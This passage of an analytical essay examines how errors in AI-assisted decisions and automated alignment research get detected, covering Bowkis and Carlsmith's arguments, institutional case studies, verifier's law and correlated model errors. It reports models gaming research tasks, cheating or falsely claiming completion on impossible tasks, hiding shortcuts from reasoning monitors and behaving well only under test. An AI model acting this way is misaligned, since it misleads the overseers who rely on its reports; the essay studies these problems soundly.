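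Combining the evidence is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest a model is safe but share an assumption that may be false. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a developer initially thinks a model is as likely to be scheming as not. A safe model would pass all ten studies, while a scheming one has a 50 per cent chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, the chance that a scheming model passes all ten is

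0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is therefore about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared assumption is false, and that a scheming model would then pass every study. The chance that it passes all ten becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.101

The chance that the model is scheming is now 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9 per cent. That is about 90 times higher than before, even if none of the ten papers contains a mistake. Another 90 studies with the same assumption would still leave it at about 9 per cent.

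Human researchers share assumptions too. But Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research are likely to be harder to find:

- Developers train AI to produce research that people approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers don't notice.
- AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. It might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, for example, which would reveal the test to the model taking it.
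- Copies of the same AI model have the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes.
- AI can produce far more research than people have time to read carefully, and the connections between so many papers are hard to trace.
- The argument that a superhuman model is safe may be too difficult for any person to follow.

In most fields, other researchers would eventually discover such errors by building on a false result and finding that it doesn't work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this. If a developer trusts a mistaken assessment and releases a dangerous model, people may discover the mistake too late to withdraw the model.

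That last step doesn't apply to every release. The incidents at Anthropic went unnoticed for up to seven months, yet the company could still investigate and respond. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, but they worry about much more capable ones.

There appears to be little direct evidence that errors are harder to find in AI research than in human research. Such evidence would be hard to get, because undiscovered errors cannot be counted. Reportedly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29 per cent. These figures show that AI can produce misleading work, but the testers knew the tasks were impossible and so could catch the deception.

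### Two proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues say that more human feedback won't solve the problem if people approve of wrong answers. One alternative is to train AI on tasks that people can mark reliably, hoping that the skill carries over to harder ones. For example, a developer could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests because it might then learn to design better ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model will learn from bad examples, and the developer can't easily tell whether the new tests are any good.

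The other remedy is scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work that would otherwise be too difficult for them. The AI might break a large question into smaller ones, or two AI models might debate until a person can settle the argument by deciding a single point. But some of the smaller questions will still need expert judgement, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers that depend on the same hidden assumption.

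Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing both approaches on problems with known answers. Non-experts could use AI to answer a question that an expert can mark, or AI could continue a research project whose results were published after the AI's training data ends. In another proposed experiment, one team would have AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would use AI to help look for them. The researchers also suggest having AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check properly.

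### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. He agrees that evaluation is a central problem but thinks its difficulty varies a great deal between kinds of research. In some research, progress means improving a number, such as a test score. Much of science is less clear-cut, but people can still check it with experiments or mathematics. He worries most about conceptual research, such as philosophy, where people can only think about a claim and argue over it.

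A lot of alignment research is experimental. One study Carlsmith cites found that when researchers penalised a model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning, it kept cheating and hid it. Experiments like this can run at computer speed, so Carlsmith would automate them first and then use AI to run a huge number of them. Many could test ways of judging conceptual work. For instance, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reach them with the model's help. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people spot them.

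The immediate aim would be to build AI that is as good at alignment research as the best human experts, rather than a safe superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks this is a much easier target, and such AI could then help with the remaining work.

He also expects commercial pressure to help. Companies want AI to find cancer treatments and plan business strategy, and they can't rely on it if it cheats or tells them what they want to hear. That gives them a strong reason to get better at evaluating its work, and some of their methods should carry over to alignment. He cautions, however, that a company can repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after a failed safety assessment. Developers may also automate AI research long before they automate biology, in which case the better methods could arrive too late.

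### Experiments with AI researchers

Two experiments in 2026 support Carlsmith's view of research that comes with a score. In one, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. This imitates people trying to supervise an AI that is more capable than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it would have with correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week, and the copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days.

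The best method then produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Some of the AI systems doing the research also gamed the task. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model pick that answer every time. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI systems working as researchers had found training methods that reduced all ten problems studied, including flattery, deception and cheating. The improvements held on tests that the AI had never seen. On the seven problems with human proposals, the best AI method beat the best idea from 28 experienced researchers. The AI had an advantage in this comparison because it kept the best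 of roughly 150 attempts, while the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The team caught the AI cheating in 2.4 per cent of cases. In most of these, the AI ran the same method again in the hope of a lucky score.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This early version scored 65 per cent on alignment, not far below the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released after its full training.

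In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. But they used so few questions that the check usually caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten of the winning methods lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points, and all ten passed. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but drops in all ten suggest that the methods do weaken instruction-following. Readers can see this because the paper's appendix gives the figures.

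### Where the disagreement remains

In both experiments, people chose the problems and the scores. Chen and colleagues, citing Bowkis and colleagues, concede that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. Somebody still has to decide whether good scores on ten known problems mean that a model is safe, and no experiment settles that. Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement, and this is probably the most serious difficulty for his plan.

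Experimental work contains many small judgements, such as which results to plot and which odd patterns to investigate. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* argues that nobody can check them all. Human science usually corrects errors in these judgements because separate groups make different mistakes, but that protection weakens if one family of AI models does most of the research.

Commercial pressure may also do less than Carlsmith hopes. A reader commenting on his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that companies can ultimately judge AI's capabilities by the revenue it earns, but must rely on human judgement, which may be faulty, to assess its alignment. Customers will complain about an AI that gets their accounts wrong, but they have no way to notice a hidden flaw in a safety assessment. With GPT-4o, customers' approval helped mislead OpenAI.

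Doing without AI wouldn't remove the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Human researchers would have to rely on the same proxies and combine the same kinds of evidence, but more slowly, while models kept improving. The Anthropic researcher also argues that staff will be able to read and understand the work of an AI about as good as they are. That would help with arguments too difficult for people to follow, but less with errors that look convincing to experts.

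Carlsmith also rejects the idea that a test is useless unless it reproduces the dangerous situation. He can be quite confident that his acquaintance Bob won't stab him with a butcher's knife, even if he has never handed Bob one. This is fair, since all science makes predictions about untried cases. But people have long experience of how other people behave when they could do harm, and much less experience with new kinds of AI. A very capable model might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, which Carlsmith considers a crucial problem.

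The evidence from existing models is mildly encouraging. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models also score better on several measures of alignment, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Those measures may also become less accurate as models improve. If each model differs only slightly from the last, evidence about one is more likely to apply to the next, and developers could find some errors while the harm is still limited. But a new ability that appeared suddenly could make the earlier evidence much less useful.

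## What the cases have in common and where they differ

OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering chatbot after four days, while Robodebt lasted more than four and a half years. The table orders nine decisions by how long the first correction took, counted from the day each took effect or came out.

| Decision | AI or automation | First outside signal | Time to signal | Time to correction | Corrected | Not corrected |
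|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | The product was an AI model | Users' complaints | 1 to 3 days | 4 days | Old model restored | Bad advice already given |
| A-level grades, England, 2020 | Statistical model | Pupils' protests | Same day | 4 days | Grades the model had lowered | Uneven generosity of teachers |
| US tariffs, April 2025 | Chatbot use alleged, not shown | Fall in share prices | 1 day | 7 days (rates), 324 days (legal basis) | Most of the increase, later the unlawful tariffs | The formula, prices shoppers paid |
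| CorMedix ruling, 2025 | ChatGPT, used by an intern | Letter from the company's lawyer | 22 days | 23 days | Ruling withdrawn | Nothing known |
| Deloitte report, Australia, 2025 | OpenAI model | Academic who spotted false references | About 7 weeks | 91 days | References | Recommendations, which nobody retested |
| *Mata v. Avianca* brief, 2023 | ChatGPT | Airline's lawyers | 14 days | 113 days | False citations | Nothing known |
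| US humanities grants, 2025 | ChatGPT labels | Lawsuit | About 4 weeks | 400 days | Cancellations ruled unlawful | Lost fellowships, possibly some payments |
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015 | Simple automation | Tribunal rulings | 9 to 20 months | 4 years 7 months | Debts, with compensation | Years of distress |
| Medicare Advantage refusals | AI's role disputed | Patients' appeals | Varies | None for the method | Refusals overturned on appeal | Wrong refusals nobody appealed |

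Outsiders noticed the problem within two months in seven of the nine cases. Correction then took between a day and just over a year, so most of the difference between these seven cases comes from how the institution reacted, not how quickly someone noticed the problem.

### What went with fast correction

Almost all the conditions favoured the A-level reversal. The harm occurred on a single morning, pupils could compare two grades, they found each other quickly, ministers could order a change, and a replacement was ready. Each of these conditions probably helps, but none guarantees a fast correction.

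DOGE's cancellation notices also went out within a few days, and the grantees waited 400 days for a final ruling. The government never changed the pass-through figure in its tariff formula, even though anyone could check it against the study the government cited. A single lawyer's letter was enough to get the CorMedix ruling withdrawn, but the importers' case took 324 days, even though they were organised and had billions of dollars at stake.

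Two of the fastest corrections happened even though nobody had the legal power to order OpenAI to withdraw its update or Trump to pause his tariffs that week. Australian tribunal members did have power over each debt before them, and they used it 431 times without stopping Robodebt. The government could also have stopped raising debts from averages at any time, but this reversibility didn't help either.

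A better guide may be whether carrying on hurt the people in charge. Trump faced rising borrowing costs, ministers faced furious families, and OpenAI risked losing users. Stopping Robodebt, by contrast, would have hurt the government because it had already counted the savings in its budget. But the CorMedix judge withdrew his ruling overnight without any comparable pressure, and nine cases are too few to choose between half a dozen explanations.

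### Errors that nobody found

All nine decisions are in the table because someone complained about them. Errors that nobody found are missing, and they probably differ from the errors in the table, because a clear comparison or a large number of victims makes an error easier to discover as well as to correct. The table therefore can't show how long a typical error lasts.

Some errors are discovered almost by accident, as the fourth intrusion by Anthropic's models was. The table has no row for the US Department of Transportation because nobody outside the department knows which of its rules AI drafted.

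The table is also biased because modern AI is new. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so by December 2026 no error involving it could have taken much more than four years to correct. Suppose an institution makes errors at a steady rate, and each is equally likely to take any length of time from zero to ten years to surface, for an average of five years. Someone who counts the surfaced errors after the first four years will find only a fifth of those made, and these will have taken an average of 16 months to surface. The table is therefore poor evidence that people correct errors involving modern AI faster than they corrected Robodebt.

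### Voters and disasters

One way to reduce the selection problem is to start with a large set of decisions, good and bad, and see which ones outsiders respond to. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, did this for US federal disaster spending, covering the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. For each county they recorded the vote share of the president's party, the damage from disasters, and federal spending on relief and on preparedness in the three years before the election. They then compared each county with itself in other elections, after allowing for the national swing, so that a county that often floods or reliably votes Republican would not distort the result.

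Voters rewarded disaster relief. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county won the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on the vote, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

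Preparedness seems to have been a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that increasing it by 1 per cent over two election cycles, which cost about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent, or $49.4 million. The saving per dollar is

49.4 / 6.7 ≈ $7.37

Adding the benefits in later cycles, with an allowance for interest and wear, raises it to about $15. These figures are uncertain, since the standard error of the 0.105 estimate implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the first figure. The next project is also probably worth less than the average project so far.

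Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters can't see the damage a flood defence prevented, but this can be at most part of the explanation. Voters rewarded relief paid to individuals but gave no detectable reward for relief that went to whole communities, such as money for clearing debris. The estimate for preparedness money paid to individuals is too imprecise to show whether voters would reward that too.

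*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports that later studies have confirmed that relief wins votes, but most did not measure spending on prevention. It argues that voters do care about prevention. In its national surveys, a large majority wanted more money for prevention even at the expense of other things, and respondents rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Real ballot measures on prevention also passed as often as other measures. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a survey experiment by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, likewise found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. Gilens and colleagues add that the state legislators in that research wrongly believed voters cared more about relief.

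The two sets of results are compatible, because people learn from a survey question about prevention that there is a choice to make, while voters may never have heard of the new flood defences. A president gets no votes for building them whether voters are unaware of them or indifferent to them, but publicity could help only if the problem is ignorance.

### Interest rates as a warning about AI

Investors have more reason than voters to think decades ahead, because they can profit from it. In an online essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that interest rates should therefore reveal whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as farming or industry did. They later developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). It concerns the real interest rate, r, which is the return on a loan after inflation:

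r = ρ + σg

Here g is the economic growth that people expect, and σ measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. The last term, ρ, measures how heavily they discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so less money is available to borrow and the real interest rate rises. With ρ at 1 per cent and σ at 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a real rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives a real rate of 31 per cent.

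Expecting to die has a similar effect. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that humanity will be extinct next year. If he borrows $10 at no interest, he expects to repay only $5 on average. He will want to borrow at any interest rate below 100 per cent.

At the end of 2022 the real rate on 30-year US government debt was 1.6 per cent. Chow and colleagues calculated what it should have been if transformative AI had a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, rising later to 4 per cent. They assumed a 15 per cent chance that its arrival would cause extinction, and growth of 30 per cent a year if it did not. Their model gave a rate of 5.9 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent without the prospect of such AI. They concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was a long way off or the market was badly wrong.

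Even if the theory is right, the rate is hard to interpret. In the same model, raising the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from 0 to 100 per cent raises the rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 per cent. A government that saw a rate of 6 per cent would know that investors expected an enormous change, but not whether to welcome or stop it.

Investors also can't collect on a bet that the world will end. Peter Thiel, a technology investor, wrote in a 2008 essay for the Hoover Institution that those who make this bet lose either way. If the catastrophe never comes, they have missed good investments, and if it does, there is nothing left to buy.

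Chow and colleagues reply that a pessimist profits if other investors come to share his view while markets are still open. They concede that he gets nothing if the catastrophe happens overnight. By their figures, a three-point rise in real rates would cut the value of a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by about 60 per cent. Suppose a trader who bets against the fund sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within ten years, and thinks other investors would notice in time in only one such case in ten. His bet has a 1 per cent chance of paying off, so he expects to gain 0.6 per cent over a decade, which could easily be less than the cost of keeping the bet open.

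They also point out that a pessimist can borrow now and spend the money, which makes sense even if market prices never come to reflect the pessimist's view. An individual can do this, but few pessimists can borrow enough to move a market in which private investors hold about $17 trillion of US government debt. Thiel's objection is much weaker for an economic boom, since investors would be alive to enjoy their winnings. Low interest rates are therefore better evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth than that they don't expect extinction.

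Real rates have risen since the essay. The ten-year rate was also 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022, and it had reached 2.95 per cent by early December 2026 (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). Investors could be starting to expect transformative AI, but there are more ordinary explanations. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) cites heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) attributes the rise to government deficits, because long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares slumped in early November.

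AI news does not seem to push rates up either. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, added up the changes in the expected long-run real rate during three-day windows around AI news in the first half of the 2020s. The changes summed to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, while the rate rose by about one point over the whole period. Budget news explained only about a fifth of that rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

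*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 releases of major AI models and also found that long-term yields fell, mostly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. Investors do seem to react to AI, but it is unclear why they react this way. In the simplest model, the falls mean that investors expected slower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, which would be an odd response to faster progress. Another possible explanation is that AI shifts wealth towards people who save a lot. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. If transformative AI can move rates in either direction, the level of rates is weak evidence about whether investors expect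 it.

### Three groups of decisions

Decisions differ in how soon anyone could discover their errors, and a single decision can contain several kinds of error, as the tariffs did.

Some errors quickly produce clear signals. If new payroll software underpays employees, they can compare their payslips with last month's and complain the same day. An electricity company that forecasts tomorrow's demand will have the true figure tomorrow. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors seem to have worked out which contractor was responsible before any definitive information was public, as Chow and colleagues note, but this came too late to save the crew.

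With other decisions, feedback comes late or covers only some of the cases. A school system that adopts a poor method of teaching reading may need several years of test results to find out, and by then many children will have learned badly. A city that builds its flood wall too low will discover this in the first big flood, which could be next spring or in sixty years. A parole board hears about released prisoners who commit new crimes, but it cannot learn which of the prisoners it kept in jail would have committed none.

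A third group of cases has no usable signal. Engineers who choose a burial site for nuclear waste need it to stay sealed for many thousands of years, far longer than any government has lasted. A research council that rejects a proposal seldom learns what the project would have discovered. A safety committee that approves an experiment on a dangerous virus learns almost nothing about the size of the risk if no pandemic follows.

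## How AI assistance may move decisions away from fast signals

A payroll error shows up on the next payslip, while a badly chosen burial site for nuclear waste may not leak for thousands of years. As institutions use more AI, a growing share of their important decisions, or of their uncorrected errors, could receive no error signal from outside. Five mechanisms could cause this. Most of the evidence for them comes from economic theory or tests of AI models, not from institutions at work.

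### Shares and numbers

Suppose an agency makes 100 decisions a year, and outsiders would notice a mistake in only half of them. If 10 per cent of the decisions in each half are wrong, the agency makes five errors that outsiders notice and five that they don't.

The agency then starts using AI, which cuts the error rate to 2 per cent for decisions that outsiders can check but doesn't change it for the rest. The share of errors that stay hidden rises from 50 to 83 per cent, even though the agency makes four fewer mistakes a year and none of its decisions has got worse. But if AI also makes analysis cheap enough that the agency takes on twice as many decisions that outsiders can't check, it makes ten hidden errors a year instead of five.

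| | Before AI | AI improves checkable decisions | AI also doubles uncheckable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors outsiders notice | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Errors nobody notices | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Share nobody notices | 50% | 83% | 91% |

A rising share is therefore a poor measure of harm. The number of hidden errors matters more, and it rises only if institutions make more decisions that outsiders can't check, or make those decisions less well. Hidden errors also make up much of the stock of uncorrected errors because they last longer.

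### AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei described "verifier's law" in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. The law is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training favours answers that score well, as it did with OpenAI's update to ChatGPT, and a fast, accurate checker can score a huge number of attempts for the model to learn from.

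Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable for this:

- Everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
- Checking an answer takes seconds.
- A developer can check many answers at once.
- The score closely tracks the real quality of the answer.
- The score shows how good an answer is, not only whether it passes.

A sudoku takes a while to solve but a moment to check. Diets are the opposite. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that is good for people would take years.

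Wei points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers have proposed. He also says that a test that was slow or contentious to mark would have been unlikely to become popular, so this is weaker evidence of AI's abilities than it sounds. Results on work that is hard to mark are more informative. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

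Wei's conditions require much more than a fast outside signal. Investors reacted to Trump's tariffs within days, but no developer could have a model announce ten thousand tariffs and record the market's response to each. England's exam grades caused protests the same day, but nobody can say which set of grades was more accurate. So AI may improve slowly even at some decisions whose errors surface quickly.

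Preparation can make checking easier. A programmer who writes a good set of test cases can then check each new program in seconds. Once developers are willing to pay for such checks, AI may therefore soon get better at tasks that are merely expensive to check, such as designing a battery that a laboratory can build and test. Spending more money helps much less when the answer depends on events decades away.

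Verifier's law on its own suggests that institutions will first use AI where feedback is good. Murray reports roughly this pattern in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, with AI use clustered in work people can check quickly, such as summaries, images and code. This could produce the outcome in the middle column of the table, where the share of hidden errors rises but their number does not. The number would rise only if institutions also used AI for decisions that are hard to check.

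### Trust that carries over to other tasks

They may do so because they have seen AI do well elsewhere. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people judge a model from the answers they have seen. They asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as maths, law and moral reasoning.

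For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the first answer didn't change people's expectations about the second, so Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to find pairs where it did. Its predictions suggest that people are more likely to revise their view after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent), which is sensibly cautious. But people sometimes revised their view in the wrong direction. Those who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident that a model would get a piece of basic arithmetic right, but Llama-2 70B, one of the models tested, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong.

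An example from the paper shows how a more capable model can give worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people find easier. If users give the first model only arithmetic, all its answers are right. If they assume the second can do any maths and give it equal amounts of all three, a third of its answers are wrong.

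Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well their answers matched what people would expect. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first, with 0.569. When wrong answers counted so heavily that a user would rely on the model only if at least 99 per cent sure of a right answer, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379. The other seven scored between 0.381 and 0.392, so GPT-4 came last by only about 0.002.

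The models are now long out of date. Every question also had a known answer, so the experiment can't show how far people trust AI on questions without one, such as how strict a safety threshold should be. The problem may be worse there, because someone who wrongly trusts a model with a thirty-year population forecast will probably take much longer to find out than someone who wrongly trusts it with arithmetic.

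People are used to judging each other's ability at one task by their performance on another. This works fairly well because a person who passes a law exam has usually learned a good deal about the law in practice too. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives the example of AI that could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to being able to practise law. An official who has watched a model write flawless code could easily make the mistake of assuming that its advice on pensions is just as good.

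### Cheap analysis and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model around two costs. The cost of doing a task with AI falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person check the result is

w × t / S

Here w is the checker's pay, S is the checker's experience, and t is the time until the result is known to be right or wrong. That time is milliseconds for an error in computer code, which the computer reports automatically, and years for an investment in a start-up. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost, even if the checker spends only an hour reading, because the checker stays responsible for any undiscovered error.

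Suppose a checker earns £2,000 a month and has an experience score of 2. Errors in a payroll calculation come out after a month, so checking it costs

2,000 × 1 / 2 = £1,000

A flood wall may not face a serious flood for 20 years, or 240 months, so checking its design costs

2,000 × 240 / 2 = £240,000

If AI cuts the cost of each analysis from £5,000 to £5, neither of these figures changes. A better checker may not help either, because one with twice the experience and twice the pay costs the same per check. Catalini and colleagues think the pay of top experts may rise faster than their efficiency.

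An institution will pay for checking only up to some limit. This gives four kinds of task, with the paper's names for them:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

When it becomes cheap enough to have AI design the flood wall, the task moves from the pure tacit zone to the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use AI for tasks in that zone without checking its work, because a firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk.

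They measure the danger by the "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. This measure can badly understate the problem. Suppose AI can cheaply do 60 per cent of tasks and people can afford to check 50 per cent, which makes the gap 10 percentage points. If AI can't cheaply do most of the tasks that people can check, up to 50 per cent of all tasks could be both cheap to automate and too expensive to check.

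People who can check AI's work may also become scarcer. People learn to spot mistakes partly by doing routine work, which AI is taking over. Catalini and colleagues cite research that found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. Each time experienced staff correct a model's work, they also produce training data for their replacements.

The model is theoretical, and its formula for the cost of checking is probably too pessimistic. A second engineer could check the flood wall calculations in a week and would find many of the possible errors, though perhaps not a wrong assumption about future rainfall. Catalini and colleagues allow for this by letting experience reduce the cost, but their formula still makes the wall 240 times as expensive to check as the payroll. AI can also make checking easier, as it did for the people who reviewed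 default judgments with an AI assistant.

When a decision's results are slow to appear, AI is likely to speed up making the decision more than checking whether it worked. The US Department of Transportation hoped to get a draft rule from Gemini in 20 minutes, but it would still have to wait just as long for accident figures to show whether the rule worked.

### When visible faults disappear

People who can't easily judge an analysis often treat visible faults as a sign of carelessness. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 analyses, of which 20 reach the wrong conclusion. Fifteen of the wrong ones have a visible fault, and so do 10 of the 80 right ones. She rejects all 25. Of the 75 she accepts, 5 are wrong:

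5 / 75 = 6.7%

Now suppose the analysts use AI, which fixes the citations and arithmetic but doesn't change any conclusions. The reviewer sees no faults and accepts all 100 analyses, 20 of which are wrong. Each analysis is at least as good as before, but the share of wrong ones among those she accepts has tripled.

| | Faults visible | Faults removed |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses accepted | 75 | 100 |
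| Wrong analyses accepted | 5 | 20 |
| Share wrong | 6.7% | 20% |

AI could make up for this by also improving the conclusions, but it would have to prevent two-thirds of the wrong ones. If it prevented half, 10 per cent of the accepted analyses would be wrong, which is still more than before. However, the reviewer no longer rejects 10 sound analyses because of bad footnotes.

The example works only because wrong analyses are six times as likely as right ones to have a fault, which makes faults a good clue. Such a link is plausible for human authors, because someone who is careless with footnotes may also be careless with the argument. It is less obvious for AI, which can invent a citation in an otherwise sound report. If the faults were spread evenly, on 5 of the wrong analyses and 20 of the right ones, the reviewer would accept 75 analyses, of which 15, or 20 per cent, would be wrong. That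 is the same share as among all the analyses, so it would not rise if the faults disappeared.

Charlotin's counts of court cases with invented material seem to have fallen during 2026, which suggests that this kind of visible fault is becoming rarer. But the counts don't measure the quality of the legal arguments, which may have improved more slowly or not at all.

Something similar can happen while a developer is training a model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its production models, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google looked at how often the model took shortcuts and how often it mentioned them. A shortcut is a way of getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Developers read a model's reasoning partly to catch shortcuts.

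Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words connected with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

A reader who relied on the wording alone would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts. If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention grew from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were not visible, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions.

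This run is a measured case of a problem growing while its visible sign shrank. It was only one small run, though, and a model gaming its score is quite different from an official writing a policy paper. The model also still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning remained worth reading.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

If an agency uses AI to write an analysis and a court or auditor uses AI to check it, the checker may repeat the original mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar the errors of more than 350 models are. Most of their data are answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

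| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic design, where Kim and colleagues had that information. Accurate models also tended to make the same errors as each other, even after allowing for shared company and design. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them. An auditor who buys a model from a different company may therefore get less independence than expected.

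Comparing models with random guessing probably overstates how remarkable their agreement is, because some wrong answers are tempting to people as well. A comparison with people would be more useful. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study of creative tasks that made one and found that models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did.

To see what this means for checking, suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with three wrong options, and gets 10 wrong. A second model, which is equally accurate, checks the work by answering the questions itself. It misses an error when it picks the same wrong answer. If the two models' errors are independent, the number it misses is

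10 × 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.3

Now suppose that both models find the same questions hard, so the second gets half of those 10 wrong, and that it then picks the same answer as the first 60 per cent of the time:

10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3

The checker now misses 3 errors in 10 instead of 1 in 30. The 60 per cent is the Helm figure, but the half is invented. A checker that finds 7 errors in 10 is still well worth having, as long as people don't stop looking for errors because a machine has already checked.

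Kim and colleagues also had some models mark the answers of others. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. An institution that writes its analyses with a new model and checks them with an old one could therefore reject correct analyses.

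In a simulation of hiring, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of that is appropriate, because a weak candidate should rank low everywhere. But if one model underrates a good candidate, applying elsewhere helps less when the next firm's model makes the same mistake.

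Kim and colleagues' data are from 2025 or earlier. If accuracy and similarity have kept rising together, current models may be more alike than the ones they studied, though that is an extrapolation. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to rely on AI checkers anyway because the checkers will cost almost nothing, and Bowkis and colleagues worry that the same will happen in AI safety research.

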